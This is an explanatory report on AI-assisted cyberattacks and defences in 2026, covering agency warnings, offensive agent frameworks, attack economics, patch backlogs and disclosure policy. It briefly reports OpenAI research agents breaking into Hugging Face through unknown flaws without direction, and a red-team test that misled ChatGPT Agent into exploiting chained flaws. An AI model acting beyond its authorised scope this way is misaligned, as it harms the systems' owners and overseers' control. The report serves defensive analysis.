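Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but in late September Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in cyberattacks. Experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation by 3 November, when NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities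 in a month.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are consistent because officials in early November were looking for attackers exploiting the many newly discovered flaws, while the attacks the agency described on 24 November used old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. AI had helped attackers find these weaknesses faster, but apparently had not yet helped them much in exploiting the new flaws.

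Many of the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects a model to hacking tools and directs it through an intrusion. Security testers had written these for legitimate work. The framework that attracted the most attention, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), its makers released it in July, and the FBI dates its malicious use to at least August. The code-hosting site GitHub stopped carrying it on 8 October, with little apparent effect. A search of internet scanning data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the count reflects how widely the tool had spread rather than how many attacks it was used in.

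Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is at least seven times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the cases are thought to involve AI.

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (FBI, 2026), uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI. It describes attackers automating several stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, and presents Artex as one example of a broader shift. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools.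 The FBI did not name any victims or say how many there were. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that in the same week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

### How much of the rise AI caused

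Agencies from three governments reported more attacks, or more use of AI in attacks, within about two months of each other. They deal with different victims and collect information differently, so they are unlikely to all be wrong about the upward trend. Their agreement does not show how much of the increase AI caused.

A breach report often shows little more than that somebody got in. If one intruder breaks into a supplier that holds data for 300 companies, the regulator may receive reports from all 300. Nobody can treat Japan's figure as a sevenfold rise in hacking without a breakdown by cause. Warnings also lead to more reports, because once agencies have told companies to look for AI-driven attacks, the companies will find some that they would have missed or described differently in the spring.

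Even a close examination may not show whether AI was involved in an attack. The FBI lists signs such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found login details, but a person with a well-written script can produce some of these too. Artex sometimes leaves its name in a victim's records, which makes those attacks easy to count, while attacks by people who hide their tools go uncounted. People can also wrongly blame AI for computer trouble that happens at a worrying time. Skinner notes that technology outages disrupted Microsoft and several federal agencies a few weeks before the FBI's warning, but officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

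AI can also contribute to an attack when the attacker doesn't use it. If a defender uses a model to find a flaw and publishes a patch, a criminal may study the patch by hand and attack companies that haven't installed it. An investigator would find no use of AI in the attack, although the attack might not have happened without the model.

The NCSC's November account is the best guide to what AI added, because the agency described how the attackers worked as well as counting them. It credited the tools with speed, thoroughness, low cost and quick learning from failure, and called the result "an uplift in capability". Its finding that the weaknesses were familiar supports the practitioners on remedies. But the uplift still matters, because people with weak security are worse off when attackers can quickly try old methods on many more targets.

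The agency's evidence also comes from attackers who mostly used cheap or resold models. Probably few of them had a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote before the Zero Energy test that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That claim is still consistent with the published record of attacks, but no longer with the test results.

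A week after the NCSC's account of the autumn attacks, its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up". According to KBY Technologies, the agency warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet government security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable and open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

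Later attacks could show which side is right. If open-weight models reach that level next year and attackers still rely on missing patches and weak passwords, the practitioners will have been right that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. If well-run organisations start to suffer intrusions through flaws that nobody had planted or noticed, as happened on Zero Energy, the evidence from autumn 2026 will have been a poor guide to later attacks.

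The evidence so far shows fairly clearly that AI has let attackers make more attempts, more cheaply, against organisations with poor security. It is much less clear whether AI has made attacks more severe. No published case shows an AI system breaking into a well-defended organisation on a criminal's or spy's behalf by a route that a skilled person could not have found. But in July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws without anyone directing them to, so a model can do something similar outside a laboratory.

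### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would follow hacking groups over time and compare those that adopted AI agents with those that did not. Intelligence agencies and security companies could do this, since they already track many hacking groups.

| Groups | Successful attacks a month, spring | Successful attacks a month, autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted AI agents | 20 | 60 |
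| Did not adopt them | 80 | 120 |
| All groups | 100 | 180 |

Attacks by groups without AI agents grew by 50%. If attacks by the adopters would have grown at the same rate without AI agents, the adopters would have made 30 attacks in the autumn anyway, so the agents added about 30. A newspaper might attribute the whole increase of 80 attacks to AI, and an investigator who counted every attack with signs of AI would say 60, but both figures include attacks that would have happened without it.

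Ambitious groups may adopt new tools first and would have grown faster anyway, which weakens the comparison. Researchers could partly correct for this by checking how quickly each group was growing before it adopted AI. They could also look for sudden changes after events such as the release of Artex in July or the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If AI is driving the attacks, the groups that use these tools should speed up soon afterwards and the others should not.

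Decoy computers, known as honeypots, would avoid the problem of changes in reporting. A researcher could set up the same decoys every month, some with old weaknesses and some fully patched, and record every attempt to break in. A government warning about AI might make people report more attacks, but it wouldn't change how the decoys record them, so a rise in attempts would be a real rise. Break-ins on the patched machines would be especially informative, since the NCSC has seen very few attacks that good security practice would not have stopped.

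Agencies could also examine a random sample of incidents from before and after the summer, using the same test for AI involvement in both periods. Most of the cases they describe now came to their attention because someone suspected AI. For each incident, they would record how long the intrusion took, which weakness it exploited, whether a patch existed, and how much the damage cost. Time and cost matter as much as the number of attacks, because ten thousand failed attempts may do less harm than one attack that closes a hospital.

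When AI developers close an account for hacking, they can see what the user asked for, which requests the model refused, and how much of its work the user had to correct. Matching those records with victims' reports would show how many of the model's attempts succeeded and what the human attackers contributed, details that are mostly missing from the public description of the 2025 campaign. Developers can't provide the same records for open-weight models, so attacks using those models, which the NCSC now sees most often, would remain the hardest to measure.

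## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI has made intrusion attempts easier, but defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Scholars discuss which side gains more using the term "offence–defence balance". The term comes from the study of war, where it describes how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it.

### Comparing the costs

Getting into a network is only the start of most intrusions. The British Library's attackers still had to move between machines, find valuable data and copy it, and somebody could have stopped them at any of these steps. A common saying in computer security is that attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to guard every entrance. Once an intruder is inside, the situation is almost reversed, because the intruder has to avoid every alarm and a single one can be enough for the defender if somebody acts on it. Speeding up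 the search for flaws therefore doesn't necessarily favour attackers.

Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that there is no single balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the argument, the balance depends on what it costs to build and manage a capable organisation, and those costs differ between actors. Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, but they presumably thought it was worth the money.

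Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the particular attacker and target, and on what each stands to gain or lose. A bank with its own security engineers may be getting safer while a local accountant is getting less safe, even if the same gang attacks both with the same model.

### When an attack pays

A criminal who is after money will attack when the expected takings exceed the cost of trying:

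chance of success × value of the target > cost of an attempt

An attacker breaks even when the chance of success equals the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a success. In March 2026, a full AI attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost about £65. If a successful intrusion is worth £10,000 to a criminal (an invented figure), the break-even chance is 0.65%, or about one success in 150 attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same job. At £70 an hour (also invented), that comes to £1,400, which raises the break-even chance to 14%, or about one success in seven attempts.

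| Value of the target to the criminal | Break-even chance with AI (£65) | Break-even chance with a human expert (£1,400) |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 6.5% | Never pays |
| £10,000 | 0.65% | 14% |
| £1 million | 0.0065% | 0.14% |

AI mainly increases the risk to small targets. It changes little for the £1 million target, which was already worth attacking even with a very small chance of success. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the prize must be at least £28,000 for an attack by the human expert to cover its cost, but only £1,300 for an attack by the AI. Organisations worth between those two sums to a thief used to be safe from this kind of attack even if their defences were poor.

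Having few users has also protected some software from attack. Zhuo and colleagues point out that developing an attack on a program costs about the same however many people use it, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. If agents can do that work cheaply, niche web services and neglected embedded devices become worth attacking too. Agents can also read a victim's files and tailor the extortion to what they find, which used to cost too much to do for each victim.

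The same calculation shows why ordinary security measures still work. If a firm is worth £10,000 to a thief and one attempt in 20 would succeed, a human attacker would lose £900 per attempt on average, while an AI attacker would make £435. If multi-factor authentication cut the chance of success to one in 200, the AI attacker would lose £15 per attempt. The scarcity of experts used to protect the firm for free, but now the firm has to pay for some protection.

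### What the example leaves out

The £65 paid for an attempt by a model that started inside the network and couldn't finish the attack. A real criminal also has to get in, choose victims, check the agent's work and turn stolen data into money, and cheaper computing doesn't remove those tasks. A failed run costs less than £65 if the agent gives up early on a well-defended target, but if the agent sets off an alarm, its owner may lose the accounts and servers needed for many later attempts.

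The risk of getting caught could matter more than any of this. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 leads to an arrest that the criminal would pay £1 million to avoid. That adds £1,000 to the expected cost of every attempt, whether by a person or an AI. For the £10,000 target, the break-even chance of success rises to about 10.7% with AI and 24% with a human expert, so AI's cost advantage shrinks from more than 20-fold to about twofold. Better detection and policing would do a lot to offset cheap attempts, but only against criminals the police can reach. A gang in a country that won't extradite its members faces almost none of this cost.

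The money a criminal makes from an attack is also a poor measure of the harm. The British Library paid Rhysida no ransom, but the attack left it without a searchable catalogue for more than two months.

### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

A flaw stays useful to attackers until defenders have found it, checked that it is real, told the software's maker, written a patch and installed it on the machines at risk. AI has made the first step so fast that the later steps now limit how quickly defenders can fix flaws.

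Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. Anyone can read this software's code, and volunteers often maintain it. The table compares the count for 2 November with the figures for May. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May totals for reports and patches with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

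| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months or so, the models found about 2,800 possible flaws a month, Anthropic reported about 650, and maintainers patched about 100. Anthropic removed duplicates from the later totals, so it probably sent reports faster than this.

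Checking the findings is the first slow step. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them by November, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. Reporting is also slow. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the rest. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings that the firms had not checked.

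The largest proportional drop comes at repair. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports but patched only 629 flaws, 12% of those reported to them. More checkers would therefore mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue, and by May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said then that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average understates repair time because it leaves out unpatched flaws, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

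Anthropic's count stops when a patch comes out, so it doesn't show how many users have installed it.

### The dispute over the figures

Patrick Garrity's figure of under 1% of flaws fixed by maintainers comes from this open-source work. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings as of about September 2026. Of these, 10.5% had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 0.8% were fixed. Most were still unchecked.

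The percentages leave out the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's first 50 or so partners found, largely in their own software. Anthropic gave no total for how many of those the partners had repaired, so Garrity's figure can't show how fast they worked. The number of repairs a month is also a better measure of progress than the share fixed, which is misleading because it falls whenever a model finds more flaws. In November the share was still only 1.7%, although maintainers had patched several hundred more flaws since May.

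Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while its ledger showed 202. The ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, so Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings were real. When Mythos examined the data-transfer program curl, its five findings yielded one vulnerability.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains the discrepancy over quality. Many of Anthropic's reports duplicated its other findings, and its rate of "true positives" includes both duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a rate of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of findings are new flaws worth fixing. The severity ratings are another weak point. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. This gap is wider than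 the one in other accounts of Garrity's work.

In May, before Garrity's count, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic was missing some patches that came out without an announcement. And it was adding reports to an already overloaded system.

The first reason no longer applies, because the 90 days for the May reports ended in August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 reports, they would cover only about 40% of the reports, or somewhat more if many reports were duplicates. Missed patches may explain part of the shortfall, but overload now looks like the main cause.

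### Why Firefox was faster

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla controls the code, employs engineers who know it, and can send updates to users' browsers. It also did the testing itself, so no outsider had to persuade it to read a report.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why companies using Claude Security patch their own code quickly. In the product's first three weeks, they used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, about 30 times the monthly patch rate for Anthropic's open-source findings. These vulnerabilities may have been simpler, and many companies were working at once. But the companies used a weaker model than Mythos, which suggests that staff and control over the code matter more than having the strongest model.

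### AI tools for defence

AI can also do some of the repair. DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a competition between systems that could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects on their own. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many of its partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. Maintainers still need to make sure a patch works and doesn't break anything else.

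In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the SQLite database, and a patch came out before they used it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The case is unusually strong evidence that defenders gained, because attackers already knew about the flaw. For most of the flaws that Mythos found, nobody knows whether an attacker would have discovered them.

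Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which regularly scans important open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. Models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But somebody still has to check each report, and OSS Scanner leaves this to the maintainers by sending them reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

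Formal verification could prevent whole classes of flaw. An ordinary test runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while a formal proof shows, in logical steps a computer can check, that a certain kind of failure can't happen on any input the proof covers. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found in the process. One proof shows that, on RISC-V chips, no input up to a set size can cause a memory error that crashes certain single-threaded test programs.

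The proof guarantees that an attacker will never find such an error, which ordinary patching can't do. But it doesn't cover longer inputs or other kinds of mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof applies only to its own model of the program and to the specification somebody wrote. They say the hard part is now writing good specifications rather than writing proofs. A proof about a software library's code would not have added the identity check that the British Library's server lacked.

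AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also lists detecting attacks, investigating them and automating the response. Woodward and Rogoyski cite security providers that say AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, and an IBM survey in which heavy users of security AI saved more than $2 million per breach on average. But the providers have a service to sell, and the organisations in IBM's survey that could afford a lot of AI may have had better security anyway. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* concludes that the strongest results still come from controlled tests and pilot projects.

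### Organisations that cannot keep up

Most of these tools help organisations that already have capable staff. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), B. Murphy and T. Stone study "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, employ few security specialists and install patches slowly. Neglecting security could be reasonable for these organisations, because attackers seldom thought them worth the effort.

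Cheaper attacks undermine that reasoning, as the £1,300 target shows. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner. An organisation that spends three years catching up with today's best practice may still be too slow.

The software these organisations use may also get less help. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on code similar to their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Models are probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. This weakness should hinder attackers too, but an attacker who knows such a system well could make up for it by combining that knowledge with the model's general reasoning. The Glasswing partners with early access were mostly working on more widely used software.

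One remedy is to put the models into products that small organisations already buy. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was working with security companies to do this with Mythos 5. A clinic could then receive an alert or a suggested patch without hiring an AI specialist, but it would still need someone to act on the alert or apply the patch.

Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. The credits pay for the use of Claude and could help automate repairs, but they don't pay volunteer maintainers to review those repairs. CSIS wants Congress to directly fund repairs for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. The patch figures support that approach because the shortage is of people's time.

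### The short term and the long term

Attackers have the advantage in the short term because they can adopt a new model immediately, while defenders still have a backlog of old flaws to clear. CSIS expects severe vulnerability until defenders have fully deployed their new tools, and sees a significant risk that attackers will outpace them before then.

In the long term, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on whether developers remove flaws faster than they create them. Suppose that widely used software contains 10,000 serious flaws and that maintainers repair 100 a month. The total will fall only if developers add fewer than 100 new ones a month.

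| New flaws a month | Repairs a month | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | About 42 years |
| 40 | 100 | About 14 years |
| 80 | 200 | About 7 years |
| 40 | 200 | About 5 years |
| 120 | 100 | Never |

Checks before release and formal proofs could reduce the number of new flaws, while better tools and more maintainers could speed up repairs. But AI also writes a growing share of new code, and CSIS cites experts who warn that it introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its work. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". That is possible because defenders can check code before attackers see it, but only if enough of them do so. Organisations that keep running unsupported software would benefit little.

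### The "defender's window"

The "defender's window" is the period when defenders have a capable model and attackers don't. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a similar level at network intrusion about seven months after Project Glasswing began, so for that skill the window was about as long as Anthropic expected.

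Mozilla used the window well, but open-source maintainers had less success. By 2 November, Anthropic had still not told them about roughly 32,900 of its findings. Many of these may be duplicates, trivial or wrong. But if a flaw is serious and an open-weight model can find it, the window for fixing it is closing before the maintainer has heard of it. The unreported findings would also be valuable to a thief, so Anthropic has to guard them as carefully as the model.

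A developer can give defenders another head start by letting them use its next model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2 in November. Each head start will achieve little if flaws still wait in the same queue for repair. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. That is the right priority, but it hadn't clearly sped up repairs by November. The dashboard's total had risen by 208 in the roughly two months since Garrity looked at it, which is still about 100 a month.

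The window also made little difference to most victims of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks, because the attackers exploited old weaknesses that these victims could have fixed without a new model.

### Signs of who is ahead

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better guide to who is winning than the number discovered, because both attackers and defenders can use a discovery. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed figures for the first half of 2026 from the security company VulnCheck. Far more flaws were on public record than a year earlier, but the number that attackers had exploited wasn't growing.

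These figures are good news for defenders, but they end before the autumn attacks, and attackers who already have enough ways in don't need new ones. Other measures would help show whether the calm is lasting.

| What to measure | A sign that defenders are gaining | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploit | The number stays flat or falls while discoveries rise | Flat in the first half of 2026 |
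| Reported flaws that still need a patch | The backlog shrinks | Tripled in Anthropic's open-source count between May and November |
| Time until most users install a patch | It is shorter than the time attackers need to exploit the flaw | Attackers already needed only days in 2025, by the NCSC's estimate |
| New flaws that a stronger model finds in the same software | Each new model finds fewer | Rose more than tenfold between Firefox 148 and Firefox 150 |

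Researchers should collect each of these separately for large and small organisations. A national average could improve because banks and cloud companies are patching within hours, even as more clinics and town councils lose their data. Insurers could help, since they know how large each customer is and what each attack cost. If losses rise among small customers but fall among large ones, AI will have helped both attackers and defenders.

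## Testing models and handling the software flaws they find

A head start helps defenders only if somebody measures a new model's hacking ability before release and passes the software flaws the model finds to people who can fix them. AI developers and government institutes know how to test models, while cyber agencies know which systems matter most, what attackers are doing and whom to warn. In June 2026 the US government tried to combine this knowledge through an executive order.

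### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) described the signed order as narrower than the May version, but Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) called it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

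*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the level or also decides whether each model exceeds it.

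The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered, let the government use it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get early access. The government can use the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to those partners. Some news reports incorrectly described this as a 30-day window before public release. Under such a framework, the NSA could have had Mythos Preview a month before Anthropic's Glasswing partners did.

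The order does not address what officials must do with flaws they find in other people's software during those 30 days. It does allow limits on how the government uses a model, so the framework may contain a rule about such flaws.

Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The clause does not cover export law, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models.

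The benchmark is also narrow, because it measures only what a model can do. The order doesn't ask anyone to test whether a model stays within its instructions. Officials would have learned from a high score that OpenAI's research model could break into Hugging Face, but not that it was inclined to.

### After the August deadline

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, 2026). An official said in early August that they had finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but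 the White House wouldn't publish it.

More than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to go through the scheme. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only companies at the meeting would receive the details and that the scheme covered only closed models. Those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the scheme may not have been finished. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a system of soft compliance. Ji thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

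On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it were published, rival states could learn which targets worry the NSA, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. Those reasons don't apply to the framework, which presumably sets out who hands over what, when, and under which protections. Companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for its rules, and a software maker can't tell whether officials have promised to report flaws in its software.

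### AI testers and cyber agencies

The US government already had a body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. When the department renamed the center in June 2025, it also gave it the job of leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. The June 2026 order doesn't mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and leaves the decision about hacking ability to the NSA.

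| Body | Where it sits | Part in testing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | The Pentagon | Decides what counts as a covered frontier model | Neither the benchmark nor the threshold |
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Runs unclassified tests | Assessments such as the July comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models |
| UK AI Security Institute | The science and technology department | Builds cyber ranges and tests models on them | Results, costs and many of the limitations |
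| UK National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Helps review test designs and advises organisations on the results | Guidance and warnings |

Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute worked well together on the Zero Energy range. The NCSC used the result to tell organisations what to change, and the Institute listed the test's weaknesses so that outsiders can judge whether the range was too easy. Nobody outside government can judge the NSA's benchmark this way.

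The British arrangement gives less reliable access to models because the institute depends on American companies' goodwill. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute to test. The NSA is in the same country as the developers, and the US government has shown that it will restrict a model.

A 2025 CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows why penetration testers and AI red-teamers belong in one team. The testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless because of OpenAI's protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for misleading the model, and the attack worked about half the time. A traditional penetration tester might have dismissed the software flaws, and an AI red team might never have looked for them. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting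 it.

The June order could have given CAISI the unclassified part of the work. CAISI could publish scores on a public set of exercises while the NSA kept a secret set based on real targets. A large gap between a model's two scores would suggest that the developer had trained for the public exercises, or that the secret ones tested something different.

### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Testing a capable model also produces real vulnerabilities. The usual way to deal with them is coordinated disclosure, which goes roughly like this:

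1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes a report that lets somebody else reproduce it.
2. The finder contacts the software's maker privately. If nobody answers, or many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help.
3. The maker reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and discusses a publication date with the finder.
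4. The maker writes and tests a patch, and warns other companies whose products contain the same code.
5. The maker releases the patch with a notice, usually under a number from the public CVE catalogue, so that users can check whether they have the affected version.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks later, when more users have installed the patch.

A publication deadline matters because some companies used to ignore private reports of flaws for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, made a 90-day limit common. If the software's maker doesn't fix the flaw in time, the team publishes it anyway. The limit can fall to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

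In July 2026, CISA, the NSA, the British and Dutch cyber security centres and Japan's emergency response team issued joint advice on running such programmes, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. They recommended that software manufacturers and online service providers use transparent processes for receiving, evaluating and repairing reported flaws. This is useful to companies with a security team to run the process, but a lot of important open-source software has no such team.

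### Thousands of reports for a few volunteers

The custom is based on the assumption that finding a serious flaw takes about as much skilled work as fixing it, so reports arrive slowly. Anthropic's models have made serious flaws easier to find than to fix, and by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them.

The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw causes problems when maintainers receive more reports than they can handle. Suppose two volunteers maintain a program, each has five hours a week for it, and checking and fixing a flaw takes eight hours. In 90 days they have about 129 hours, enough for 16 flaws. If an AI developer sends them 300 reports at once and keeps to the deadline, it will publish 284 flaws that have no patch. If it drops the deadline, the volunteers will need more than four and a half years to fix them all, and somebody else's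 model may find the same flaws long before then.

If every report came with a tested patch that the volunteers could review in three hours, they could deal with 43 flaws in 90 days. That would be a big improvement, but 257 flaws would remain. The developer would have to send the worst flaws first and hold back the rest.

Secrecy is also harder to rely on. A 90-day embargo on publishing a flaw made sense when nobody else was likely to find it in the meantime. Now that several companies and hobbyists are running similar models over the same code, the maintainer may get duplicate reports, and an attacker may be running the model too. Shorter deadlines would suit Mozilla or Microsoft, which can pay people to meet them, but for a project maintained by two volunteers they would mean more flaws published without patches.

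So a single deadline for everyone no longer works. AI developers could agree with each project on a monthly limit for reports, except for flaws that attackers are already using. They could also pay maintainers for their hours, since a company with the money to find 300 flaws in a program can probably help fund the fixes.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June order called for a clearinghouse to be set up within 30 days to handle the flood of reports. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle and said it had already started taking in vulnerabilities. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports.

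Gold Eagle is supposed to stop several organisations from scanning the same code, confirm which findings are real, and put the urgent ones first. An official told The Record that engineers from industry and government were also working on fixes. Removing duplicates would spare our two volunteers a lot of reading, but the engineers could help them more by adding hours of skilled work. The number of patches those engineers deliver would be the best measure of the programme.

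Companies don't have to fix anything Gold Eagle sends them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't specified who would run the initiative day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. The experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help setting priorities.

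Data protection is the most serious of these questions, because spies would want Gold Eagle's list of unpatched flaws. According to The Record, administrators were already collecting flaws in July while still building a way to distribute them without leaks. The official also said that Gold Eagle depended on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire that September, and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

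### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

Some of the agencies that help defend software also break into it. The NSA advises on Gold Eagle, decides on covered models and may use those models before anyone else outside the developer. It also collects foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting zero-days, which gives it a reason to leave some of them unpatched.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017. An agency that knows of a newly discovered, non-public flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, circulates the submission to the other agencies, and any with an interest in the flaw can object to the recommendation. If they can't agree, a board decides. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, as well as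 departments such as Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and foreign relations. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

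An important gap in the charter is that agreements with private companies or foreign governments, including nondisclosure agreements, can limit what the government may disclose. Under the June order, the government promises developers nondisclosure terms for their models. Outsiders cannot tell whether those terms also affect flaws that the government finds by using a model.

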